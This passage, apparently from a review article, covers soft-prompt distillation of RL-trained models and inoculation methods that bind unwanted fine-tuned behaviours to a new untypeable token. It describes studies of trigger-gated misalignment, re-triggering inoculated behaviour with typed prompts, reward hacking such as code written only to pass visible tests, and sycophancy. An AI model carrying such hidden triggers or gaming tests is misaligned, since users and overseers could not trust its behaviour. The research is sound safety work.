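In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure on a large scale, using the simpler likelihood loss. They studied 23 cases with 20 pairs of models, each pair taken from before and after reinforcement learning (RL), a form of fine-tuning that rewards a model for successful answers. The models had 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the RL had trained them in mathematics, programming or multi-step software tasks. In each case, the fine-tuned model answered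 questions and a checking program usually removed the wrong answers. The researchers then trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the original model more likely to produce the remaining answers.

Their measure of success, recovery, is the percentage of the gap between the original and fine-tuned models' scores that the soft prompt closes. For example, RL raised the mathematics score of GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B from 76.53 to 90.21. With the soft prompt, the original model scored 89.67, a recovery of 96%.

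Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of the 23 cases, though in one of the 22 the prompted model also received the fine-tuned model's predictions of where the bugs were. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of each prompt by its score on the test benchmarks. In one run, recovery peaked at 93% but ended at 86%. This selection can't explain the whole result, because in a separate experiment on four fine-tuned versions of one model, they used the final vectors and recovery still averaged 92%.

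Much shorter prompts also worked. By Nordby's measure, 2 vectors recovered 51% of the improvement from RL training on the GPT-OSS mathematics task, 8 recovered 74%, and 32 recovered 90%. Recovery was 93% with 256 vectors and fell to 88% with 512.

#### Reading the result

The vectors themselves revealed almost nothing. Across six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting word than to any other word, though in five of the models they had moved far from it.

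Zhang and colleagues learned more by comparing the predictions of the original, fine-tuned and prompted models on the same answers to 100 held-out mathematics questions. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the original and fine-tuned models, measured by KL divergence. It mostly raised the probability of tokens such as "?", "But" and "Check", and lowered that of "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The prompted model questioned its intermediate results where the original would have continued.

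Written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap. This shows that the original model doesn't act on the description as it acts on the vectors. The same thing happened when Gemma correctly described its long-answer token. But the result doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words", because they had already put a good part of it into words, and a few failed instructions can't rule out a better one.

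Another possibility is to express the soft prompt as a weighted mixture of many written prompts:

log p(t) = Σ wᵢ log p(t | promptᵢ) − log Z

where t is a possible next token, wᵢ is the weight of prompt i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A solver looks for the weights that best match the soft prompt's predictions. If a soft prompt for cheerful reviews came out as 0.8 times "Write a positive review" and −0.4 times "Write a negative review", a person could understand it. A preregistered plan for this would start by recovering a known written prompt, then add noise to its embeddings, and only then move on to a trained soft prompt. No results seem to have followed.

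Choosing the written prompts is the difficult part, because a mixture can't reveal a strategy that none of them mentions. The mathematics prompt would be a hard test, since the relevant instructions had almost no effect. A mixture might still do better than any single instruction, because a weight above 1 amplifies an instruction's effect.

### Selected or built?

A successful imitation invites the following argument:

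1. The original model's weights have not changed.
2. A short soft prompt makes this model behave like the fine-tuned one.
3. So fine-tuning selected something that the original model already contained.

The first premise is true by construction. The second depends on which behaviour the researcher tests. One of Zhang and colleagues' four fine-tuned models was trained to follow instructions, and its programming score fell from 58.6 to 52.7 as a side effect. The soft prompt that imitates this model instead raised the original model's programming score to 62.6. It reproduced the improvement in following instructions but not the loss in programming ability, which a researcher who studied only the soft prompt would have missed.

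In 15 of the 23 cases, the prompted model scored at least as well as the fine-tuned one. This is useful for someone who wants a capable model, but a higher score doesn't mean that the prompted model imitates the fine-tuned one more closely. A researcher who wants to examine the fine-tuned model should compare the two models' predictions, including on topics unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Even if the premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion, because the vectors might supply part of the behaviour instead of selecting it, and the two models might reach the same answers in different ways. The soft prompt shows that the original model can check its results when it receives certain vectors, but fine-tuning may have produced the same behaviour by changing other parts of the computation.

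The word "contained" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, a model contains any behaviour that some input can make it produce. The argument is interesting only in a stronger sense, in which the model has already learned most of the behaviour and the vector adds little. Whether a model contains a behaviour in this stronger sense depends on how much a vector can add.

### How much one vector can hold

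Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single trained vector can make a frozen model reproduce. They trained a separate vector for each text, placing it in front of the text and training it to make the model predict that text. They then looked for the greatest length at which the model still predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct preceding text.

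With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of text, or a few pages of a book. The model can predict many words of ordinary English without the vector. To remove most of this advantage, Kuratov and colleagues also tested words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, and one vector was still enough to reproduce 792 tokens.

There is a simple upper limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(db) cases, and a token from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log₂ V bits, so

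number of tokens ≤ d × b / log₂ V

Llama-3.1-8B has embeddings of 4,096 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Training reached about a fifth of this limit for random words.

The capacity depends on how surprising a text is rather than on its length. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about a text by about 4,900 bits for old books, 4,800 for recent fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. If this continued, a prompt of 256 vectors, as long as Zhang and colleagues', could hold more than 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

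Zhang and colleagues note that the length of a soft prompt doesn't measure how much information the RL update contains, because each vector holds thousands of continuous values. In their GPT-OSS experiment, the 256 vectors contain 737,280 trained numbers.

Storing a text is different from learning a skill, however. Sastre and Rosá trained their Austral Tower token on only one article, and the model still wasn't reliable on the article's facts. Kuratov and colleagues trained their vectors only to trigger a fixed sequence, and didn't test whether the model could use the text. The capacity results show that a vector could carry a behaviour, but not that any particular soft prompt does.

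### Held-out tests and random behaviours

Testing a soft prompt on held-out questions can rule out the possibility that it only stores answers, since stored answers don't help with new questions. If performance carries over, the model must be computing something. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompts work reasonably well on held-out questions. In their length experiment, 2 vectors recovered half of the improvement, even though the training set had 13,804 responses, far more than 2 vectors could store. This is fairly strong evidence that the original model could already do most of the mathematics.

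But held-out questions can't rule out that the vectors supply a new rule, because a compact rule could work on every question of a certain kind. To estimate how much the vectors can supply this way, a researcher needs a control task of similar complexity that the model can't have learned before, such as an arbitrary rule for relabelling answers. If the control needs as many vectors as the real behaviour, the number of vectors is no evidence of what the model already contained.

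Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show how testing with soft prompts can mislead without a control. Unlearning methods are meant to remove information from a trained model, and researchers had used soft prompts to check whether any of it was left. Chen and colleagues tested models trained on facts about invented authors, models that had then gone through unlearning, and models never trained on those facts. In all three groups, about three vectors on average were enough to produce the target answer. Someone who tested only the models after unlearning would have concluded that the facts were still there, but the test gave the same result for models that had never been trained on them.

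They then trained soft prompts to produce strings of random characters. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. These random strings were almost certainly not in any training set, so the model must have gotten them from the vectors.

Each of these soft prompts had to produce only one fixed answer, so it could easily store that answer. A prompt that works on hundreds of new questions is much better evidence. The length needed also depends strongly on the amount of training. With about three times as many training steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. Conditional distances are therefore meaningful only if the training budget is the same for every behaviour and model being compared.

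Counting bits would be fairer than counting vectors. One could round the numbers in a trained soft prompt more and more coarsely until it no longer produces the behaviour on new questions, then compare the size of the smallest working version with the equivalent for the control task. This would still give only an upper limit on the number of bits needed, because another soft prompt might produce the same behaviour with fewer.

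### Why a failed search proves little

If training finds no soft prompt for a behaviour, one may still exist. For example, in Nordby's pathfinding experiments, the loss was lower with 16 vectors than with 64, although the longer prompt had four times as many trainable numbers. Most runs ended while the loss was still falling, because Nordby had a single consumer graphics card. In another test, with 64 vectors, the smallest Pythia model learned to repeat a nine-token string almost perfectly but not a five-token one. The shorter string is surely no harder for the model to repeat, so training must have gone wrong.

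The same happened with larger models and budgets. Zhang and colleagues' 512-vector prompt did worse than their 256-vector one, and Chen and colleagues restarted some runs up to ten times before finding a vector that worked. This weakens Nordby's argument that a model can't hide an ability from gradient descent. Training follows the slope of the loss from its starting point, so it won't find the ability if no slope leads there. Nordby accepts that a search can depend on its starting point and settings.

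The behaviour might also be present in a form that no input vector can trigger. In Petrov and colleagues' small models, a prefix failed where a LoRA of the same size succeeded. The LoRA may have created a new ability, or it may have reached an existing one that the prefix couldn't. A failed search is informative only after repeated attempts, and only if the same procedure reliably finds soft prompts for other behaviours that the researcher knows are in the model.

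### Evidence from the fine-tuned model itself

A soft prompt for the original model can't show what happened during fine-tuning, because it never interacts with the weights that fine-tuning changed. Other methods examine those weights directly.

The Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is that fine-tuning can attach a behaviour to the fixed tokens in a chat template that mark whose turn it is. Every conversation contains these tokens, which would explain why the behaviour appears in conversations on unrelated subjects. A researcher can test this by changing the template around the same question and checking whether the fine-tuned model still shows the behaviour. A soft prompt can't test the hypothesis, because it adds new positions to the original model. It can only show that attaching a behaviour to fixed positions would work. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only the answer's tokens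 to attend to the soft prompt, 80% of its benefit remained, so a few fixed positions can influence a whole answer without changing how the model reads the question.

#### A persona that existed before fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tests the "selected" explanation during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Nadaf first looked for a matching structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represented the speaker.

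Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions for each of four unrelated domains. The directions for different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples while removing the shared directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

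Adding the directions, like training a soft prompt, supports the conclusion that the original model can produce the behaviour. Removing them during training also tests whether fine-tuning uses what the original model already had, a question that soft prompts leave open. The result suggests that it does, but the evidence is weaker than the drop to zero implies, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The intervention may have blocked learning from these examples in general, not just the spread of the behaviour to other subjects.

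Nadaf used only one model and acknowledges that the origin of the structure is still an open question. The directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Qwen's earlier instruction training might have created them.

#### Traces on unrelated text

Someone who trains a soft prompt to imitate a fine-tuned model has to choose the questions, which is difficult without knowing what the fine-tuning was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that works without this knowledge. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each position, then translated it into words with a version of Patchscopes. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's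 activations to exaggerate what the fine-tuning had changed.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its activation differences yielded "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice yielded "stocks", "investments" and "high", and when the researchers amplified the difference, the model included investment tips in its response to a request for a joke. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with this information identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

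These differences appear even in text that is unrelated to the fine-tuning and has no chat template, so some of the changes from fine-tuning don't depend on template tokens. Training a soft prompt to match answers on the fine-tuned topic does not push it to reproduce this trace. The trace identifies a topic but doesn't show whether the original model already had the behaviour. It may also result largely from training on many similar examples. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well.

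## Binding a fine-tuned behaviour to a new token

Training examples often teach something useful and something harmful at once, and the developer may be unable to separate the two. The developer can put a new token in front of the harmful examples during fine-tuning, so that the model shows the harmful behaviour mainly when the token is present, and then remove the token before release. This is a variant of inoculation prompting, which uses an ordinary sentence instead of a new token.

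### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduce the method with a simple case. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits. In a second run, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. (A system prompt is an instruction the developer places before the conversation.) When tested without that prompt, the second model answered in English but still often used capitals.

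The likely reason is that the prompt leaves less for fine-tuning to change. The likelihood loss pushes up the score of each token in a training answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The capitals still get the full push because the prompt doesn't mention them.

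If this explanation is right, the prompt has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which often become misaligned on unrelated subjects too. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented almost all of this wider misalignment, while a meaningless string and a prompt about ordinary coding did not help. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt inoculates better if it elicits the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning.

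Another, simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a model may learn to show a behaviour whenever some fixed text is present, whatever that text means. In a 2026 blog post, Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant text reproduced a substantial share of the published benefit.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on commercial models. According to Africa and Holmes, the company's risk reports describe using the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

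### How the behaviour comes back

Inoculation prompting leaves the behaviour in the model, and anyone can bring it back with the training prompt or sometimes with a different one. Tan and colleagues report that their inoculated coding models still became misaligned when prompted with "You write secure code", though their introduction gives this prompt as "You write insecure code".

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned under the inoculation prompt, under harmless prompts of a similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on answers that the model had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

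Diluting the harmful data doesn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem. When the system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned.

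### Replacing the sentence with a token

Africa and Holmes replace the English sentence with a token that users can't type. Their method has three steps.

1. Train the token's two embedding rows on the frozen model, using the questions about matched pairs of answers that did best in their pilot sweep.
2. Fine-tune the model with a rank-32 LoRA on 5,000 examples while the token's rows stay fixed. Half of the examples have the token as their entire system prompt and an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. The other half are clean. They have neutral or unrelated system prompts, or prompts that negate the English description of the behaviour, and their answers are harmless.
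3. Remove the token's rows and deploy the fine-tuned model without them.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, with three random seeds for each. The main tasks were reckless advice on extreme sports, finance and medicine, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A method could succeed trivially by teaching the model nothing, so the harmful and clean examples both included a feature the model was meant to learn, at least one sentence of historical background.

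Three scores measure the result. The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions when the system prompt contains the English inoculation prompt or a close variant. Leakage is the average danger of the model's advice, from 0 to 1, under system prompts that don't ask for danger. Retention is the share of answers that include historical background. The table gives the sports results for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order.

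| Method | Trigger rate (%) | Leakage | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 |
| English prompt | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 |
| English prompt, some clean examples | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 |
| English prompt, same clean examples as the token | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 58.7 |
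| New token | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 |
| Gradient routing | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.11 | 89.2 / 12.7 / 75.7 |

On Qwen, the trigger rate falls from 32.1% with the English prompt and some clean examples to 0.1% with the token and more clean examples. The extra examples explain little of this drop, since the rate with the English prompt is still 27.9% when the same examples are used. Inoculation can also create a trigger, as well as leave an existing one in place. On OLMo, the trigger rate was only 1.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but between 7.2% and 13.9% after fine-tuning under the English prompt.

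However, with the same clean examples, the token leaks about as much as the English prompt. Most of the improvement over plain inoculation prompting comes from those examples, which cut Qwen's leakage from 0.29 to 0.14 without any token.

A low trigger rate for the English prompt is also unsurprising, because the model trained with the token never learned to give reckless advice under that prompt. For a harder test of whether any typed prompt works, Africa and Holmes tried 21, including translations, descriptions of a reckless adviser and imitations of the token's name. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised this model's danger score at most 0.02 above the original model's score under the same prompt. For models inoculated with the English prompt, the increase was between 0.17 and 0.51.

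The protection was weaker on medical advice, where a typed prompt raised Gemma's danger score by 0.27. The sports result also depends on how answers are scored. When Africa and Holmes later counted only dangerous advice that a novice might believe, one typed prompt raised Gemma's share of such answers by 37 percentage points.

### What the token loses, and where it fails

The token can absorb wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour. On OLMo, only 26.5% of finance answers and 14.8% of medical answers kept their historical background. With the English prompt and the same examples, the figures were 53.3% and 57.5%. An untrained token didn't cause this loss, so training the token must have caused it.

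The fine-tuned OLMo's internal predictions provide part of the explanation. When the token is in the system prompt, they shift towards words such as "originated" and "Began", which could open a historical account. Clean examples counteract this by showing the wanted feature without the token, but doubling the number of different clean examples raised retention on OLMo's finance task only from 26.5% to 29.7%.

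Four more tasks tested other kinds of behaviour. Each pair of columns in the table compares the English prompt with the token, using the same clean examples. The models are again Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, except that the sycophancy task omits Gemma, which did not learn the behaviour.

| Task and measure | English prompt typed: English label | English prompt typed: token | No request for the behaviour: English label | No request for the behaviour: token |
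|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric (% misaligned when typed, otherwise gaming score out of 100) | 14.0 / 7.7 / 5.5 | 1.6 / 3.4 / 0.0 | 15.5 / 15.4 / 22.2 | 15.4 / 15.3 / 18.6 |
| Code written only to pass the visible test (%) | 72.9 / 79.7 / 72.5 | 29.7 / 73.7 / 10.4 | 4.3 / 5.7 / 5.6 | 4.4 / 5.4 / 5.6 |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with a wrong answer (%) | 55.2 / 33.3 | 61.5 / 26.7 | 20.1 / 14.8 | 27.4 / 18.1 |
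| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.6 / 23.8 / 23.8 | 50.0 / 54.2 / 40.6 | 17.2 / 17.7 / 19.2 | 20.2 / 20.2 / 19.7 |

The token works well for gaming a metric and, on two of the three models, for the coding task. The third model, Gemma, already wrote such code 96.9% of the time when asked before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could raise that rate only slightly.

The token failed more clearly on sycophancy. It barely reduced how often Qwen agreed with wrong answers, from 29.8% without any inoculation to 27.4%, and on OLMo it raised the rate from 14.9% to 18.1%. The token's training pairs showed the assistant agreeing with wrong answers, while the fine-tuning data showed it agreeing with correct ones. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the failure, because a token trained on pairs that matched the fine-tuning data did about as badly.

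The harassment scores are harder to interpret. The English prompt for this task directly orders the model to be mean, and the original Qwen and OLMo already scored 59 and 65 under it. Fine-tuning under that prompt seems to have taught the models to answer the order as mildly as the training data does, which fine-tuning under the token did not do. This can't explain Gemma's score, which rose from 13 before fine-tuning to 54.2 afterwards. Neither method led to much harassment when nobody asked for it.

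### Hiding a behaviour or deleting it

Gradient routing, the last method in the sports table, is meant to delete the behaviour, and it has no label for a user to type. Africa and Holmes tested a version called GRAFT, by Ward and colleagues, which adds two small sets of weights to every layer. Harmful examples update only one set, while clean examples update both. Before release, the developer deletes the set that the harmful examples updated.

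GRAFT leaked less than the token in 11 of the 12 combinations of main task and model. It also nearly eliminated harassment on Qwen and OLMo, scoring about 4 compared with 20 for the token. But the harmful examples also contained the historical background, so deleting one set of weights removed some of that background. With GRAFT, Gemma kept it in 13% of sports answers, compared with 89% with the token. OLMo was the exception, with 76% for GRAFT and 49% for the token. GRAFT failed to train properly in 3 of the 11 further combinations.

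The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. Africa and Holmes tuned GRAFT's learning rate for each model on the sports task and reused it for every other task, where a different rate might have worked better. They didn't tune any settings for the token's fine-tuning. They also marked every harmful example, whereas GRAFT is meant for cases where some go unnoticed.

Which method is better depends partly on whether the developer wants to keep the behaviour. For example, some developers might want to offer knowledge of cyberattacks only to trusted users. In that case, whoever runs the model can put the token's two rows back to unlock the behaviour.

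### Controls

When Africa and Holmes put the rows back into the released models, the danger score rose to between 0.52 and 0.55 above the original model's. This shows that the models had learned the reckless behaviour and that fine-tuning had hidden it behind the token.

They also fine-tuned models with two untrained tokens. One kept the embedding of "thing", which was also the trained token's starting embedding. On Qwen's sports task, this token raised the danger score by 0.52 and typing "thing" raised it by 0.47. We should expect similar increases, since the model receives almost the same vector in both cases. After fine-tuning with the trained token, typing "thing" had no such effect.

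The other untrained token had random numbers for its embedding. No word shares its vector, but on Qwen, typing the single letter "z" still raised the danger score by 0.27. The model had apparently learned to respond to any system prompt one token long. On the coding task, the random token leaked 4 to 11 times as much as the trained one. It came close to the trained token only on Gemma's sports task.

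Africa and Holmes also trained the English prompt on the token's pairs, using a small LoRA, to separate the effect of training the label from the effect of making it untypeable. The table averages sports and finance over the three models.

| Label | Leakage, untrained | Leakage, trained | Trigger rate, untrained | Trigger rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.126 | 0.123 | 17.9% | 25.7% |
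| New token | 0.152 | 0.129 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Replacing the English prompt with any new token, even an untrained one, accounts for nearly all of the fall in the trigger rate. Training the token stops the behaviour from being triggered through "thing" and "z", which the trigger rate doesn't measure, and returns leakage to about its level with the English prompt. This reduction in leakage is small on sports and finance but much larger on the coding task, where OLMo's leakage was 65.6% with the copy of "thing" and 5.6% with the trained token.

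### How far the token lies from anything a user can type

Africa and Holmes suggest that the trained token works because it puts the model into a state that typed text can't reach. To test this, they ran Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with the token as the system prompt and with about 1,040 typed system prompts, most of them single random tokens. In each case, they recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt and averaged them over the middle third of the layers.

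isolation = distance from the token's activation to the nearest typed one / median distance from a typed activation to its nearest typed neighbour

extent = largest distance that any typed prompt moves along the token's direction / distance that the token moves along it

Isolation is the distance from the token's activation to the nearest typed prompt's activation, divided by the usual distance between a typed prompt's activation and its nearest neighbour. If those distances are 16 and 2 units, the isolation is 8. The token's direction is the change in activation that the token causes, after removing the two directions in which the typed prompts vary most. Extent is the furthest that any typed prompt moves the activation in this direction, as a percentage of how far the token moves it. If the token moves it 10 units and no typed prompt moves it more than 3, the extent is 30%. A well-hidden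 token should have high isolation and low extent.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any point stands apart from the others along its own direction, so Africa and Holmes computed a baseline for these numbers by treating each typed prompt in turn as if it were the label. The "typed prompts" columns give the 95th percentile of the prompts' isolation and the 5th percentile of their extent.

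| Model | Isolation: trained token | Isolation: copy of "thing" | Isolation: trained token, frozen model | Isolation: typed prompts | Extent: trained token | Extent: typed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 31% | 98% |
| Gemma | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 77% | 92% |
| OLMo | 22.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 47% | 111% |

After fine-tuning, the trained token lies outside the range of typed prompts on all three models and in all 12 runs on sports and finance. The copy of "thing" lies among the typed prompts. This fits the recovery tests, in which typing "thing" worked for the copy but not for the trained token.

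The measurements are less useful for predicting whether the method will work. The sycophancy token was well isolated on both models, with values of 4.3 and 30.8, yet the behaviour still appeared without any label. Africa and Holmes treat isolation as necessary but not sufficient, since no model without it resisted typed prompts. But there were few such cases, because the only trained tokens that were not isolated were the harassment tokens on Qwen and Gemma.

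Isolation also only shows that typed text can't reproduce the token's effect. A user might get the same behaviour another way, and stronger searches recovered part of the behaviour on Gemma and OLMo.

### Fine-tuning makes the link

The frozen-model column shows that the token wasn't isolated on Gemma or OLMo before fine-tuning. It also had little effect on the models' answers. As a system prompt, it shifted them towards reckless advice by at most 1.6 nats on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. It had an effect on OLMo, but so did any other one-word system prompt, including "thing".

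After fine-tuning, the same token added 32 to 72 nats, so fine-tuning had built nearly all of the link between the token and reckless advice. Africa and Holmes kept the token's rows fixed throughout, so fine-tuning stored that link in the LoRA. The Piggyback Hypothesis proposes that something similar can happen by accident with the fixed tokens of a chat template.

The embedding alone could not have revealed what the token would come to do. OLMo is the clearest example. Its trained row stayed close to "thing", so a nearest-word reading would return an uninformative word, and the model's own description of the token was no better. Yet OLMo's token was the most isolated of the three after fine-tuning. Conversely, the random token's row was farther from every real word than any trained row was, but its activation was at the edge of the typed prompts. Africa and Holmes found no relation between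 a row's distance from the vocabulary and the token's isolation.

The embedding carries some information, because the frozen models could use the token to recognise reckless advice. That information seems to help fine-tuning attach the behaviour to the token, since the behaviour leaked less with trained tokens than with untrained ones.

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts inoculate better when they elicit the behaviour more strongly. The token had only a weak effect before fine-tuning, yet it matched the English prompt on leakage. The clean examples may explain this difference, because they directly train the model to behave well when the label is absent. If so, the label needs only to be recognisable, and it matters less how likely it makes the harmful answers before fine-tuning.

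### Tokens that look equally good

Two tokens trained in the same way can also work very differently. On the coding task, Africa and Holmes trained four tokens for Qwen on the same kind of data. After fine-tuning, the models' leakage, the rate at which they wrote code that passed only the visible test when nobody asked for it, ranged from 4% to 14%. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds changed this rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, so most of the difference comes from the tokens.

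Nothing measured before fine-tuning identified the better tokens. Accuracy on the development questions ranged from 90% to 98% across tokens, but it didn't predict leakage. Another measure, taken on the frozen model, picked the right token in 4 of 6 cases on sports and finance, compared with 3 expected by chance. The choice hardly matters on those two tasks, because leakage differed by at most 0.011 between tokens. For a narrow task like coding, a developer would have to fine-tune the model with several tokens and test each result.

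### Training the whole model to understand the token

A token can also get its meaning from training that changes the model's weights. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron family on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The synthetic documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave normally elsewhere. They then taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode.

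When the token was absent, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% with no intervention. On six broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Wanted habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over. Misalignment did not fall when the system prompt contained the token's name in ordinary text and the model hadn't seen the documents. The documents therefore mattered, though even documents about a mode in which the model relates everything to baking reduced misalignment somewhat.

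The method was no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, with which the model gave risky advice less often and showed about the same level of broader misalignment. It was also sensitive to its settings. Using more than 300 million tokens of documents made the results worse, and settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work consistently at 30 billion.

Prompts without the token could also trigger the behaviour. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", the model gave risky advice in 51% of cases, slightly more than without any intervention. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had a similar but weaker effect. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, none of these prompts produced any risky advice.

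A likely cause of the leak in O'Brien and colleagues' method is the English around the token. Their system prompts were full sentences about a mode or environment, and the model could learn to respond to those words as well as to the token. In a smaller test that supports this, Africa and Holmes attached the token to the English prompt, and Gemma's trigger rate stayed at 28%. Africa and Holmes suggest that the method did worse than ordinary inoculation prompting because it lacked the step of fine-tuning under the token, but that can't be right, since O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune with the token in the system prompt.

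In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a new token to train a model to keep hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. They first continued the model's pre-training on biology papers, putting the token before each sentence that a scoring method rated as hazardous (about 40% of the sentences). They then fine-tuned the model on hazardous questions, training it to answer when the response started with the token and to refuse otherwise.

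On Qwen2.5-14B, the token method reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on general-knowledge tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training only the refusals reduced the hazardous score to 1.9%, but also the general score to 47.9%, because the model refused many harmless questions. The token method refuses harmless questions less often, though in open-ended tests it still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions.

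Users could not reduce refusals by typing the token into a question. Refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, even when the model received it as a single token. In the fine-tuning data, the token had always stood directly before the answer, a position that only the operator controls. The link Lee and colleagues trained between the token and the behaviour therefore depends on the token's position as well as its vector, and examining the embedding alone would also miss this.

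Training the whole model also makes the token harder to study. Midtraining and continued pre-training change the weights along with the embedding, so a researcher can't attribute a change in behaviour to the new embedding rows alone. Africa and Holmes also change the weights in their second step, but they could first test the token on the original model and so tell what fine-tuning had added.
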